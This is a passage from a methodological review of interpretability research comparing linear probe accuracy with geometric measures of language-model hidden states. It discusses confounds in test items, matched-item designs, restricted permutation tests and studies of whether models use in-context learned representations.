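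The choice of dimensions could explain why accuracy fell. The 15 dimensions are 1.3% of Gemma's 1,152, and the researchers selected them by how much they contributed to the overall variation between sentences, not by any relation to idioms. If the category lies in directions with little variance in Gemma's deeper layers, as truth did in Llama-3.3-70B, a linear probe on all 1,152 dimensions might decode it easily. Bollepally and colleagues did not report such a probe, and they leave non-linear probes to future work.

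The supplementary results are ambiguous. They include Cohen's $d$ for individual dimensions, which is the difference between the class means in standard deviations, averaged over the layers. The highest value was 1.94 in Llama and 1.24 in Gemma. Under the accuracy formula, a difference of 1.24 would let a single dimension classify 73% of sentences correctly. But with 40 sentences and 1,152 unrelated dimensions, the best dimension in a layer would reach roughly 1.1 by chance. Llama's value is much harder to explain by chance.

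A numerical problem may also have lowered the probe's accuracy. In *Cosine Misleads*, a study of models that process both images and text, Zhang, Fang and Liang (2026) standardised every dimension before fitting their probes. They explain that accuracy would otherwise have depended more on the size of the hidden states than on what a probe could decode from them. Bollepally and colleagues do not mention standardising. The effect could be larger in deeper layers if the values there are larger.

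Gemma's early accuracy is very unlikely to be due to chance, since a probe guessing at random would get 34 or more of 40 sentences right only about four times in a million. But the input vectors contain no context, so the probe must have relied on the words in each sentence rather than the figurative meaning of the whole phrase.

The agreement between the two measurements in Llama is also weak evidence. Llama's distances might have risen with depth anyway, as Gemma's did. A difference in the test items can also raise both measurements. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) found that task format explained both perfect probe accuracy and clearly separated clusters.

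### Changes that a near-perfect probe misses

Distances can be more informative when accuracy is too close to 100% to vary much. Yeh and Li (2026), in *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG*, studied retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system looks up documents and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. They sampled 200 questions from each of four datasets and tested Gemma3-27B, Llama4-17B and Qwen3-Next-80B. They compared prompts with no document, a relevant document, and a random document retrieved for a different question.

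They analysed the hidden state of the prompt's last token, from which the model predicts the first token of its answer. They used PCA to reduce it to 16 dimensions and scaled every vector to a length of 1, which removes the effect of growing norms. They then trained linear probes to tell two types of prompt apart, and reported accuracy along with the average distance of the test items from the decision boundary:

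$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{|\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}_i + b|}{\|\mathbf{w}\|}$$

In the final layer, probes had high accuracy, often 100%, at distinguishing prompts without a document both from prompts with a random document and from prompts with a relevant one. But the distances differed a lot. On TriviaQA, the average distance for Gemma was 0.78 with a random document and 0.31 with a relevant one, compared with 0.71 and 0.43 for Llama and 0.54 and 0.25 for Qwen.

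This difference corresponded to a difference in behaviour. Yeh and Li gave the instruction-tuned version of Gemma TriviaQA questions that it could answer unaided. It declined to answer 97.6% of the time when the questions came with a random document, compared with 3.1% when they came with a relevant one. The version without instruction tuning declined only 3.8% of the time with a random document, and random documents mostly did not shift its hidden states.

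A small shift can still have a large effect on the answer. When given a relevant document, the instruction-tuned Gemma correctly answered 65.2% of the hard TriviaQA questions, which Yeh and Li define as the ones it got wrong without a document. Yet they infer from the small distances for relevant documents that these documents often fail to influence the model enough on hard questions.

Small values of the distance measure are also uninformative. The measure averages absolute distances, so items on the wrong side of the boundary increase it just as correctly classified ones do. Even if the two types of prompt did not differ, vectors of length 1 spread evenly in 16 dimensions would lie about 0.20 on average from a boundary through the centre.

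When Yeh and Li compared prompts that had only a relevant document with prompts that also had distracting ones, the distances were between 0.18 and 0.27, while probe accuracy ranged from 46% to 98%. Gemma on StrategyQA and Qwen on TriviaQA both had a distance of 0.26, but probe accuracy was 98% for Gemma and 60% for Qwen. Counting distances on the wrong side of the probe's decision boundary as negative would have distinguished these cases.

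Chun, Polo and Chung (2026), in *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models*, also found that the geometry changed while accuracy stayed high, this time within a single response. They gave Ministral 3 8B Reasoning 256 nested logical expressions with 31 operations each. A shorter expression of the same kind is "((True and False) or (True xor True))". The model worked through the operations in a fixed order, writing down each result. At fixed points in the response, they grouped the hidden states by whether a chosen operation came out true or false, then trained linear probes and calculated a measure called manifold capacity.

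Capacity is based on how many dimensions two classes need to remain separable. Suppose we project the hidden states onto a randomly chosen subspace. Clearly separated classes will remain linearly separable even if the subspace has few dimensions, while others need many. If $N^*$ is the number of dimensions needed, the capacity for two classes is

$$\alpha = \frac{2}{N^*}, \qquad N^* = \big\langle \|\Pi_{\mathcal V}(\mathbf{t})\|^2 \big\rangle$$

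$N^*$ is calculated from the hidden states after multiplying each by +1 or −1 according to its class. $\mathcal{V}$ is the cone of all sums of these signed vectors with non-negative weights, $\Pi_{\mathcal V}$ finds the point in the cone closest to a random Gaussian vector $\mathbf{t}$, and the angle brackets denote an average over many such random vectors. If all 256 signed hidden states pointed the same way, $N^*$ would be ½ and the capacity 4. If they were all at right angles to each other, only the positive half of the components of $\mathbf{t}$ would remain, so $N^*$ would be 128 and the capacity about 0.016, regardless of the labels.

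The capacity for an operation's result rose sharply just before the model wrote the result down, then fell. It rose again, though less, when the model needed the result for a later operation. Probe accuracy also peaked just before the model wrote the result down, but it stayed above 90% during the next two operations, by which time capacity had fallen almost to its random baseline. Capacity followed the same pattern in two other models, and in a task that required judging from a description whether a person met a list of criteria.

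Chun and colleagues interpret probe accuracy as a sign that the model has retained a result, and high capacity as a sign that the result is ready for use. The divergence between the two measures is unsurprising because a trained probe can find differences along directions with little variance, while a random projection loses them because it roughly preserves relative distances.

The claim about readiness is harder to establish, because the model's later layers also have trained weights and might pick out such a direction as well as a probe can. The best evidence for the claim is when capacity rises. In one experiment, the model wrote asterisks in place of the logical expression, and the capacity for earlier results still rose when the computation required them. This makes it unlikely that capacity rises only because the model is about to write those results out, but it does not show that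 the model would fail if capacity stayed low.

### When the two measurements concern different properties

Zhang and colleagues found that cosine similarity ranked models almost in reverse order of accuracy, which looks like the most extreme disagreement. They studied vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Some of these models generate a series of vectors called latents before they answer. Developers train each latent to match the model's encoding of the relevant part of the image, and often treat high cosine similarity between the two as a sign of quality.

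The researchers trained five versions of Qwen2.5-VL-3B that differed in how they learned to produce latents, and tested them on V\*Bench, a set of 191 multiple-choice questions about details in images. They also trained linear probes to predict the letter of the correct answer, one on the hidden state that produces the answer and one on the last latent.

| Version | Cosine with target | V\*Bench accuracy (%) | Probe on answer state (%) | Probe on latent (%) |
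|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.555 | 70.2 | 69.1 | 32.5 |
| Noise added during training | 0.556 | 71.7 | 66.0 | 41.9 |
| Matching stopped partway through training | 0.464 | 69.6 | 64.9 | 33.0 |
| Latents in two stages | 0.777 | 57.1 | 50.2 | 35.6 |
| Latents in three stages | 0.769 | 57.1 | 48.7 | 34.6 |

Across the five versions, V\*Bench accuracy correlated at −0.94 with cosine similarity and at +0.98 with the accuracy of the probe on the answer state. Both correlations depend almost entirely on the contrast between the two staged versions and the other three. Among those three, the correlation is +0.73 for cosine similarity and 0.01 for the probe, though three models are too few to support a conclusion. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a correlation over five models is only descriptive. They checked that it held when they left out any single version, but each check still included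 at least one staged version.

In four of the five versions, the probe on the latent scored below 37.2%, the accuracy of always guessing A, which was the correct answer to 71 of the 191 questions. Zhang and colleagues compare the probe with a chance level of only 25%. The model also seemed to make little use of the latents. Setting them to zero, adding noise or replacing them with latents from another question changed V\*Bench accuracy by at most 4.2 points, or about eight questions.

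The cosine similarity and the probe test different properties. A latent could match the encoding of a red car perfectly and still contain no information about the letter B, because the letter assigned to "red" changes from one question to the next. A probe trained to predict the object's colour would be a fairer comparison with the cosine similarity.

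## Confounds in the test items that mislead both measurements

A confound is another feature of the test items that varies with the property being studied. Because probe accuracy and representation distance are measured on the same items, a confound can raise both scores. It can therefore produce the agreement between them that researchers often treat as confirmation that a model encodes the property.

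### How much a second positive result adds

Suppose each measurement gives a positive result 90% of the time when the model encodes the property, and 20% of the time when it does not. A positive result is then 0.9/0.2 = 4.5 times as likely if the model encodes the property, so by Bayes' theorem it multiplies the odds in favour of encoding by 4.5. If the two measurements make independent errors, two positive results multiply the odds by

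$$\frac{0.9}{0.2}\times\frac{0.9}{0.2} = 20.25$$

Starting from even odds, two independent positive results raise the probability that the model encodes the property to 95%. If one confound drives both measurements, so that they always give the same result, the second positive adds no evidence, and the two together multiply the odds by only 4.5, which gives a probability of 82%.

Most real cases lie in between. Suppose one test set in ten contains a confound that makes both measurements positive, and all other false alarms are independent. If each measurement has an overall false-alarm rate of 20%, its rate in test sets without the confound must be 11.1%. When the model does not encode the property, both measurements are positive in $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.111^2$ = 11.1% of cases, compared with 4% if all errors were independent. Two positive results therefore multiply the odds that the model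 encodes the property by 0.81/0.111 = 7.3.

A researcher may therefore gain more from better items than from another measurement. If better items cut the false-alarm rate of a single measurement from 20% to 5%, one positive result multiplies the odds by 18.

### Three kinds of reasoning from three datasets

*Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* provides the clearest example of a confound that misled both measurements. The researchers tested whether Qwen3-14B, a 40-layer model, represents three kinds of reasoning differently. Deduction applies rules to reach a necessary conclusion, induction generalises from examples, and abduction looks for the best explanation. Each kind was tested with 250 questions from its own benchmark: LogiQA 2.0 for deduction, ARC-Challenge for induction and αNLI for abduction.

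At every layer, a logistic regression was trained to predict the kind of reasoning from the hidden state of the prompt's last token. Cross-validated accuracy was near chance in the early layers and reached 100% at layer 32. None of 5,000 shuffles of the labels gave accuracy as high.

The geometry at layer 32 looked just as convincing. For every pair of classes, the separation ratio (the distance between the two centroids divided by the average distance of items from their own centroid) was above 1. With about 200 items per class, sampling error alone would produce a ratio of about 0.1. Hull contamination, the share of items that fall inside another class's region, was less than 1.5% when estimated using nearest neighbours. A two-dimensional plot showed three clean clusters.

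The benchmarks differ in format and subject as well as in the reasoning they call for. LogiQA and ARC questions both have four possible answers, but LogiQA's come with a passage and ARC's are about science. αNLI gives two observations and asks which of two hypotheses explains them. A probe that detected only which benchmark a question came from would identify the reasoning type correctly every time.

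The rise in accuracy with depth is not evidence that the probe detects reasoning rather than format, either. All the prompts followed one template and ended in the same words, so a probe on the last token cannot detect anything about a question, including its format, until attention has brought in information from earlier tokens.

### The format controls and the steering test

To find out what the probe had detected, the researchers first trained another probe to predict the source dataset. It also reached 100% accuracy, which was inevitable because the dataset labels and the reasoning labels divide the questions in exactly the same way.

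They then trained a classifier on only the number of possible answers. They report 33.3% accuracy, which is chance, but take it as confirmation that this number is an easy cue to exploit. The result is also odd, because a classifier that labelled every two-answer question as abductive and every four-answer question as deductive would be right 66.7% of the time.

Leaving out αNLI, so that every question had four possible answers, barely lowered the original probe's accuracy. Something else must therefore separate LogiQA from ARC, such as vocabulary, topic, the presence of a passage or the kind of reasoning.

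The main control was a residual analysis. The researchers used ridge regression to predict each hidden state from the source dataset, the number of possible answers and the length of the model's response. They subtracted the prediction and trained new probes on the residuals. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, both for probes that predicted the kind of reasoning and for those that predicted the dataset. The researchers conclude that format explains the entire separation.

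That conclusion goes too far. Regressing the dataset label out of the hidden states subtracts each dataset's average hidden state. Since each kind of reasoning has its own dataset, this moves the three centroids to almost the same point, and would do so even if Qwen represented deduction perfectly. The researchers acknowledge that the analysis may remove genuine signal, and suggest that future work regress out only the number of answers and the response length. Their controls show that the design cannot distinguish reasoning from format, so neither the perfect accuracy nor the clusters are evidence that Qwen represents different kinds of reasoning.

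The researchers also looked for differences in Qwen's written solutions. They compared each solution with short descriptions of the three kinds of reasoning, using the cosine similarity of last-layer hidden states. The intended description was the most similar in 42.5% of cases, compared with 33.3% by chance. They interpret this as evidence that Qwen uses a largely uniform strategy. But with several hundred solutions, the excess over chance is about five standard errors, so it is unlikely to be luck. Raw last-layer cosines are also a crude measure, because a few dominant dimensions can determine them.

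Finally, they tested whether the clusters affect Qwen's answers. They had Qwen retry questions it had got wrong while they added a vector, pointing from one class centroid towards another, to its layer-32 hidden states. Qwen answered 40.0% of the questions correctly with this vector, compared with an average of 31.7% with random vectors of the same length. Five of the 20 random vectors did at least as well as the class vector, which gives a p-value of (5 + 1)/(20 + 1) = 0.286. Adding two vectors at once made the output incoherent, whether they were class vectors or random ones.

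The steering test used at most 15 questions, so 40.0% represents no more than six correct answers, and only a large effect could have been significant. The result doesn't support the idea that the clusters guide Qwen's reasoning, but it is only weak evidence against it.

### Matched items

The most direct remedy is to build items that differ only in the property. For grammatical number, a researcher could proceed as follows:

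1. List the features that might vary with number in the test set, such as sentence length, word frequency, topic, source and the noun's position.
2. Write sentences in pairs that are equal on all of them, such as "The key to the cabinet was old" and "The keys to the cabinet were old". If the noun's ending is a concern, use nouns like "deer", so that only the context, as in "this deer" and "these deer", indicates the number.
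3. Keep both sentences of a pair in the same part of the data when splitting it into training and test sets. Otherwise, a probe that recognises "to the cabinet" from a singular training sentence may label its plural partner "singular", which can push accuracy below chance.
4. Check that a classifier with no access to the model cannot predict the labels from surface features that should be equal.

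Matched sentence pairs built from a few templates cover only a small part of the language, so a result on them may not hold for ordinary text.

Sometimes researchers cannot write the test items themselves. *Excess Separability* uses probes to detect benchmark contamination (test questions in a model's training data). It has to compare questions the model has seen with questions it has not, and the two sets must be otherwise alike. By the study's standard, someone who reads only the text should do no better than chance at guessing which set a question belongs to.

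The study describes three ways to meet this standard. Developers can randomly split a pool of questions before training and include only one half in the training data. They can also commission a new benchmark to match an existing one, as others did with GSM1k, whose arithmetic problems match those of the older GSM8K in number of solution steps, size of answers and how often people solve them. Finally, researchers can compare the training and validation parts of a single corpus. Only random assignment balances features nobody thought to match. If the items in the two sets still differ in length, researchers can sort them into ten length bands and discard surplus items until both sets have the same number in each band.

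### Training on one format and testing on another

When test items can't be matched perfectly, a researcher can make the confound useless to the probe by changing it between training and test. For example, they could train a probe for number on questions and test it on statements, or train it on sentences about animals and test it on sentences about furniture. Maudslay and Cotterell's test of structural probes on pseudowords follows the same logic. Ideally, deductive, inductive and abductive questions would each appear in several formats, with one format held out for testing.

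Distances allow an equivalent test. Suppose the gap between the plural and singular centroids is (1, 3, 0) in questions and (1, 0, 3) in statements. The first dimension encodes number, and the other two reflect a different confound in each format. The squared centroid distance is 10 in both formats, mostly because of the confounds. The dot product of the two gaps is

$$1\cdot 1 + 3\cdot 0 + 0\cdot 3 = 1$$

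which contains only the part that the formats share. This is the cross-validated distance from earlier, with the data split by format instead of at random. In RSA, the researcher can keep only pairs that consist of one question and one statement, so that a shared format cannot bring any pair closer together.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* trains a probe on each of 25 tasks to predict whether patching a hidden state into another run will succeed, then tests it on the other 24. In both Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, 587 of the 600 combinations scored above chance. The average AUROC was 0.66 for Llama and 0.63 for Qwen, compared with 0.84 and 0.80 on unseen questions from the training task. Much of what the probes learned was therefore specific to one task.

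Transfer was better between tasks with the same type of reasoning (0.71 for Llama and 0.67 for Qwen) than between tasks with different types (0.65 and 0.62). Format may explain part of this difference. For Llama, the three arithmetic tasks transferred better to one another than to or from tasks of any other type, but they were also the only tasks with numerical answers.

Successful transfer rules out only confounds that change between training and test. If plural sentences are longer in both questions and statements, a probe that detects length will transfer perfectly. Failed transfer is also ambiguous, because the model may encode number the same way in both formats while the probe has learned a confound that was easier to detect in the training format. Training on several formats at once and testing on a new one makes this less likely.

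### Shuffling labels within a format or position

An ordinary permutation test does not detect confounds. Suppose a test set has equal numbers of singular and plural nouns, with 80% of the plural nouns in questions and 80% of the singular nouns in statements. A probe that detects only questions can then classify nouns as singular or plural with 80% accuracy. Shuffling the labels across all items breaks their link with questions, so accuracy on the shuffled labels falls to about 50%, and 80% looks highly significant.

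If the researcher instead shuffles the labels separately among the questions and among the statements, 80% of the labels in questions are still "plural". A probe that detects questions still scores about 80% on the shuffled labels, so the probe trained on the real labels has to score higher than that. The same restricted shuffle works for RSA and for centroid distances. But for the three kinds of reasoning, shuffling labels within each dataset would change nothing, because every question in a dataset has the same label. When a restricted shuffle leaves the labels unchanged, researchers cannot use the data to separate the property from the confound.

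The chain-of-thought study's shuffling of labels within positions, described earlier, works the same way. Probes trained on the shuffled labels averaged an AUROC of only 0.55 for Llama and 0.53 for Qwen, while those trained on one random label per position reached 0.62 and 0.60. Probes can thus detect position to some extent, but position alone poorly predicts whether a patch will succeed.

Differences between questions could still confound the results, because patches may succeed at most positions of an easy question and at few positions of a hard one. The researchers tested each probe on unseen questions, so it could not have memorised which ones were easy, but it could have learned what easy questions have in common. Shuffling the labels within each question would control for this, because every question would keep its success rate.

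### A surface classifier as the baseline

Another approach is to measure how well surface features alone predict the labels. The baseline in *Excess Separability* uses four sets of features: the average of the tested model's input vectors, short sequences of characters, simple statistics such as length and the share of digits, and the probabilities that an unrelated language model assigns to the text. None depends on anything the tested model computes after its input layer. The study applied this baseline to three comparisons of seen and unseen text.

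| Seen and unseen items | How the sets differ | Accuracy of the surface classifier |
|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA, a set of Wikipedia texts | Unseen texts are more recent | about 86% |
| The Pile, a training corpus | Training part and validation part | 49% to 52% |
| PIQA, a benchmark | Random halves, one added to the training data | 51% to 52% |

On WikiMIA, a probe with 86% accuracy would provide no evidence that the model has memorized anything, because texts from different dates differ in topic and vocabulary, and the probe could be detecting those differences. Distances would probably group the texts by date too. The study deliberately gives no verdict on this set.

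Subtracting the surface classifier's accuracy from the probe's gives a difference that depends on how many surface features the researcher includes. In simulations without contamination, the study used the largest such difference across layers as its test statistic. The nominal false-alarm rate was 5%, but the actual rate was 3% with 96 surface features, 53% with 400 and 99% with 1,200. As features were added, the surface classifier had more weights to learn from the same number of items, and its accuracy fell from 65% to 57%. This drop made the probe appear to have found information beyond the surface features.

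The study therefore looks at how the probe's accuracy changes across layers. It gives each layer a weight $w_\ell$, and the weights add up to zero, so the surface classifier's accuracy $A_0$ cancels out:

$$\sum_\ell w_\ell\,(A_\ell - A_0) = \sum_\ell w_\ell A_\ell$$

But surface differences can also make probe accuracy vary with depth. The study split the unseen WikiMIA texts into two groups with different surface features and trained probes on Pythia models to tell the groups apart. Accuracy rose to a peak in the middle layers and then fell, varying by up to 29 points between layers. So a middle-layer peak that researchers might attribute to the model's computation can come from surface differences between the items. The study subtracts this accuracy curve as a correction.

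The corrected method gave one significant result in four tests, with a p-value of 0.0075, on models that other researchers had deliberately trained on half of PIQA. That result came from a model trained on each question 7 times, while a model trained on each question 50 times gave no significant result. The correction was a noisy estimate, and including its uncertainty raised the p-value to 0.0745. The simplest use of a surface classifier may be to check the items before probing. If it scores well above chance, the researcher should look for better items.

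### Partial correlation in RSA

In RSA, a researcher can write down a table of predicted distances for the confound as well as for the property. Let $r_{DP}$ be the correlation between the measured distances and the property's table, $r_{DC}$ the correlation between the measured distances and the confound's table, and $r_{PC}$ the correlation between the two predicted tables. The partial correlation is

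$$r_{DP\cdot C} = \frac{r_{DP} - r_{DC}\,r_{PC}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{DC}^2)(1-r_{PC}^2)}}$$

A partial correlation measures how well the property predicts the distances after both are linearly adjusted for the confound. Suppose the distances correlate at 0.30 with the table predicted from number and at 0.60 with the table predicted from topic, and the two tables correlate with each other at 0.50. The numerator of the partial correlation is 0.30 − 0.60 × 0.50 = 0, so topic accounts for the entire correlation with number. If the distances had correlated at 0.40 with number, the partial correlation would be 0.14.

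The adjustment depends on how accurately the table measures the confound. Suppose topic fully explains the correlation between the measured distances and the number table, but the researcher's topic table correlates at only 0.7 with the true topic distances, with errors unrelated to anything else. The correlations with topic shrink to 0.42 for the measured distances and 0.35 for the number table. The partial correlation is then 0.18, although its true value is zero. When the property and the confound coincide completely, as reasoning and dataset did, $r_{PC}$ is 1 and the formula becomes zero divided by zero.

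### Learning how much each feature adds to the distances

Jalouzot, Sobczyk and colleagues (2024), in *Metric-Learning Encoding Models Identify Processing Profiles of Linguistic Features in BERT's Representations*, fit many features to the distances at once. For every pair of sentences, they record which features differ, then learn a weight for each feature. In the version they tested, the predicted squared distance between sentences $i$ and $j$ is

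$$\hat d_{ij}^{\,2} = \sum_f w_f\,\Delta_f(i,j), \qquad w_f \ge 0$$

where $\Delta_f(i,j)$ is 1 if the sentences differ in feature $f$ and 0 if they do not. The four nouns from the RSA example show the advantage. "Dog" and "dogs" had a squared distance of 9, "dog" and "table" 16, and "dog" and "tables" 25. A weight of 16 for the noun and 9 for its number fits every pair exactly, whereas an RSA for number alone gave a correlation of zero.

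Jalouzot and colleagues measure a feature's importance with conditional permutation. They shuffle only the part of the feature that the other features cannot predict and record how much worse the fit becomes. A feature that merely correlates with an important one should therefore score low.

They applied the method to BERT's representations of generated sentences. A linear classifier decoded each of the most important features almost perfectly at every layer, so decoding could not rank them, but their importance for the distances differed widely. In short sentences, the most important feature was whether the sentence was a question or a statement, followed by the type of subject ("he" or "the boy") and then tense, whose importance peaked at layer 5. The person of the subject ("he" or "I") became significant only from layer 7. The order was the same in 25 other copies of BERT trained from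 different random starting weights. In an untrained BERT, the importances hardly changed with depth.

Jalouzot and colleagues argue that their method is less prone to false positives than probing because it includes possible confounds. But perfect decoding of tense is not a false positive if the claim is only that tense is decodable.

Careful design also left little to separate in three of the four datasets, where the features were at most weakly correlated. In the fourth, which combined more linguistic phenomena, some features remained strongly correlated. The tested version of the method also assumes that features add up independently, so it would miss a case where tense matters more in questions than in statements. The full method allows such interactions.

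### Predicting the hidden states themselves

Shen and colleagues reverse the direction of an ordinary probe. Their encoding probe uses ridge regression to predict a hidden state from a list of known features. They measure the share of variance it fails to explain,

$$UV = \frac{SS_{\text{res}}}{SS_{\text{tot}}} = 1 - R^2$$

where $SS_{\text{res}}$ is the squared error of the predictions and $SS_{\text{tot}}$ is the total variation in the hidden states. They then remove one set of features, refit the regression and record how much the unexplained share increases.

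Suppose a model's hidden states are 50% predictable from all the features, 46% without the syntactic ones, 35% without the lexical ones and 20% without either. The syntactic features then contribute 4 points that no other features can supply, and the lexical features contribute 15. Another 11 points could come from either group, and the regression cannot divide them between the two. If the features identified every word exactly, a part-of-speech label could add information only for words such as "love", which can be a noun or a verb.

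For BERT, Shen and colleagues represented words with fastText vectors, which do not depend on context. Removing either the word vectors or the syntactic features increased the unexplained variance at every layer, and removing the word vectors increased it more. They conclude that BERT encodes syntax beyond what word information can explain.

Two details weaken that conclusion. The syntactic features included the word's position and the length of the sentence, and BERT adds position information to its input vectors, so position may account for part of the effect attributed to syntax. The fastText vectors also don't fully capture word identity. A linear probe predicted part of speech from them with only 62.8% accuracy, so the part-of-speech labels may have supplied information about the words that the vectors lacked. A stricter test would enter position separately and give each word its own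 indicator.

The encoding probe is more clearly useful for showing that a decodable property can account for little of a hidden state. In the top layers of a speech model that Shen and colleagues trained to identify speakers, an ordinary probe could recognise speech sounds above the majority baseline. But removing the phonetic features from the encoding probe hardly changed its error in those layers, while removing speaker identity left nearly all the variance unexplained.

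Rankings of different features require more caution, because a feature set with more dimensions can explain more variance. In a version of the same speech model without the speaker training, Shen and colleagues reduced the word vectors from 100 dimensions to 25, the size of their acoustic feature set. The measured contribution of word information fell to 57% of its original value, and to 29% with 10 dimensions. They therefore trust comparisons of the same feature across models more than rankings of different features within one model.

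## Whether the model uses what it encodes

Even with perfectly matched test items, neither probes nor distances show whether the model relied on a property to produce its output. Researchers test this by comparing the hidden states with the model's behaviour, or by altering the hidden states and checking whether the output changes.

### Words on a hidden grid

A useful test case is a property that the model can only have learned from its prompt. In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) arranged common words such as "apple", "sand" and "math" at random on a grid, for example 16 words on a 4-by-4 grid. They gave Llama-3.1-8B the list of words visited by a random walk, which starts at one word and keeps moving to a random horizontal or vertical neighbour. Without seeing the grid, the model had to predict a possible next word, which could be any neighbour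 of the last one. This task is called in-context graph tracing.

Park and colleagues averaged each word's hidden states over the latest 50 words of the walk and plotted the averages along the two directions in which they varied most. When the walk was long enough, the words formed a grid in the plot for layer 26. They also ran the experiment with words arranged in a ring. "Apple" and "orange" were close together at layer 6, as their ordinary meanings would suggest, but on opposite sides of the ring at layer 26, as in the arrangement used to generate the prompt.

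To put a number on this, they used the Dirichlet energy:

$$E = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,\|\mathbf{h}_i - \mathbf{h}_j\|^2$$

Here $\mathbf{h}_i$ is the average hidden state of word $i$, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 if words $i$ and $j$ are neighbours and 0 if they are not. A low energy means that neighbours have similar hidden states. But the energy also falls to zero if all the words have the same hidden state. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, therefore divide it by the same sum over all pairs of words. They add a second measure, distance correlation, which correlates the Euclidean distance between every two words with the number of steps between them on the graph. This is RSA with the graph as the hypothesis. (Statisticians use the same name for a different quantity.)

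In this example, three words are in a line, with "car" between "apple" and "bird". The table gives both measures for four ways a model might represent them.

| Positions of apple, car and bird | Normalised energy | Distance correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 on a straight line | 0.33 | 1 |
| (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 1), a right-angled bend | 0.50 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 4 on a straight line | 0.38 | 0.76 |
| 0, 2, 1 on a straight line, so in the wrong order | 0.83 | −0.50 |

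In the first row, both pairs of neighbours are 1 apart and the outer words are 2 apart. The sum counts every pair in both orders, so the energy is 2 × (1 + 1) = 4 and the total over all pairs is 2 × (1 + 1 + 4) = 12. The ratio is 0.33, and no arrangement of three words in a line can have a lower ratio. The bend raises the energy but not the correlation, because the outer words are still the farthest apart. For a 4-by-4 grid, the normalised energy is 0.20 if all the words are equally far apart and 0.0375 if they form a perfect grid.

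### What the grid in the hidden states shows

As the walk got longer, the energy fell, reaching its minimum shortly before Llama's accuracy began to rise quickly. Park and colleagues take this as a sign that the model learns the structure before it can make valid predictions. The order fits that reading but does not show that the predictions depend on the geometry.

A simpler process could also produce the geometry. Suppose the three words start with vectors at right angles, and attention adds to each word the vector of the word before it in the walk. "Apple" and "bird" always follow "car", while "car" follows each of them half the time. The average hidden states are then (1, 1, 0) for "apple", (½, 1, ½) for "car" and (0, 1, 1) for "bird". These lie on a straight line at equal distances, with the lowest possible energy and a distance correlation of 1, although the model has only added information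 about the previous word. This process alone would not explain why the geometry often keeps improving over hundreds of words, but it shows that a layout can match the graph without the model having inferred the graph.

The model could also predict valid words without using geometry, by finding an earlier occurrence of the current word and repeating what followed it. Park and colleagues compared Llama with an idealised version of this strategy, which succeeds whenever the current word has already occurred. With 25 words and a context of 50, their formula gives it an accuracy of $1 - (24/25)^{50}$, or 87%. Llama's accuracy on a 25-word grid followed a different curve, rising slowly and then faster. This rules out perfect copying, but not copying that becomes more reliable as examples accumulate.

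A model may not follow the structure that has the most variance. In another test, Park and colleagues arranged the days of the week on a ring in a shuffled order. The two main directions of variation still showed the usual order from Monday to Sunday, and the new order appeared only in the third and fourth. Given enough context, Llama still followed the new order. A researcher who plotted only the two main directions would have wrongly predicted that Llama would follow the usual order.

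### Equal geometry, unequal predictions

Lepori and colleagues asked whether models can use such a layout later in the same prompt. They tested the 4B, 12B and 27B versions of Gemma 3 and OLMo-2-13B, all trained to follow instructions. Each model worked with four graphs: 4-by-4 and 5-by-5 grids, and lines of 16 and 25 words. For the lines, the prompt listed random pairs of neighbours instead of a walk.

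Lepori and colleagues presented the words in two ways. In the prefilled condition, the list was at the start of the model's reply, so the model only had to continue it. In the instruction condition, the list was in the user's message and the model had to give the next word in its reply, so a few formatting tokens separated the last word of the list from the answer. For each combination of model, graph and condition, they chose the list length with the highest distance correlation.

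With 1,000 random assignments of words to positions, the models predicted a valid word reliably in the prefilled condition but poorly in the instruction condition. Worse geometry cannot explain the gap, because both measures were about equal in the two conditions and slightly favoured the instruction condition. Lengthening the lists to 1,500 items did not help.

Lepori and colleagues conclude that the layout is largely inert. They define inertness relative to a context, so the same representation can be inert in one task and play a causal role in another. Their result supports the narrower claim that good geometry does not guarantee good predictions. The models may not have used the geometry even in the prefilled condition, because copying earlier transitions would often have been enough. In the instruction condition, a model also has to look back for the last word of the list, and it could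 fail at that step even with a perfect grid in its hidden states.

### Two steps down

Their second task is harder to solve by copying. After the list of words, they gave the model examples of a rule, such as "move two steps down the grid". Each example paired a starting word with the word it leads to, and the model then had to apply the rule to a new word. The words were related only by their positions, so a model had no basis for inferring the rule unless it had worked out the layout. Lepori and colleagues call this adaptive world modelling. They usually gave ten examples, but gave six for the two-step rule on the 4-by-4 grid, where only eight are possible.

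The open models did poorly in every configuration. Their best results included about 40% on the 4-by-4 grid for both the one-step and the two-step rule.

For the one-step rule, the right answer is always a neighbour of the new word, so guessing among the neighbours seen in the list gives a baseline. On a line of 16 words, 15 words have a successor. The guess is always right for the first word, which has one neighbour, and right half the time for the other 14, which have two. The expected accuracy is therefore (1 + 7)/15 = 53.3%. The baseline is 52.1% for the line of 25 words, 33.3% for the 4-by-4 grid and 31.2% for the 5-by-5 grid. An accuracy of 40% on the 4-by-4 grid is thus less than seven points better than guessing.

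That guess always fails for the two-step rule, but another guess can work on the 4-by-4 grid. The starting words are in the top two rows and the answers are in the bottom two, so six different examples use 12 of the 16 words. The new word is the thirteenth, and the answer is one of the remaining three. A model that picked one of those three at random would be right a third of the time. Given this baseline, which Lepori and colleagues do not report, 40% accuracy is weak evidence that the models used the grid at all.

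### Failing to encode and failing to use

A wrong answer on the rule task could have several causes, and Lepori and colleagues checked three of them separately.

| Possible cause | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The model did not encode the graph | Measure the geometry of the words in the list | The words generally came to mirror the graph |
| The model could not infer the rule from examples | List the coordinates of every word, then give the same kind of examples | Accuracy was usually much higher, and above 75% for some models on the 4-by-4 grid |
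| The graph was not available where the model needed it | Compare the energy of the same words in the list and in the examples | The energy was higher in the examples |

The first two checks together are strong evidence that the models had information they could not apply. The models encoded the layout, and some could infer the rule when the layout was written out, but they did not use the encoded layout to infer the rule.

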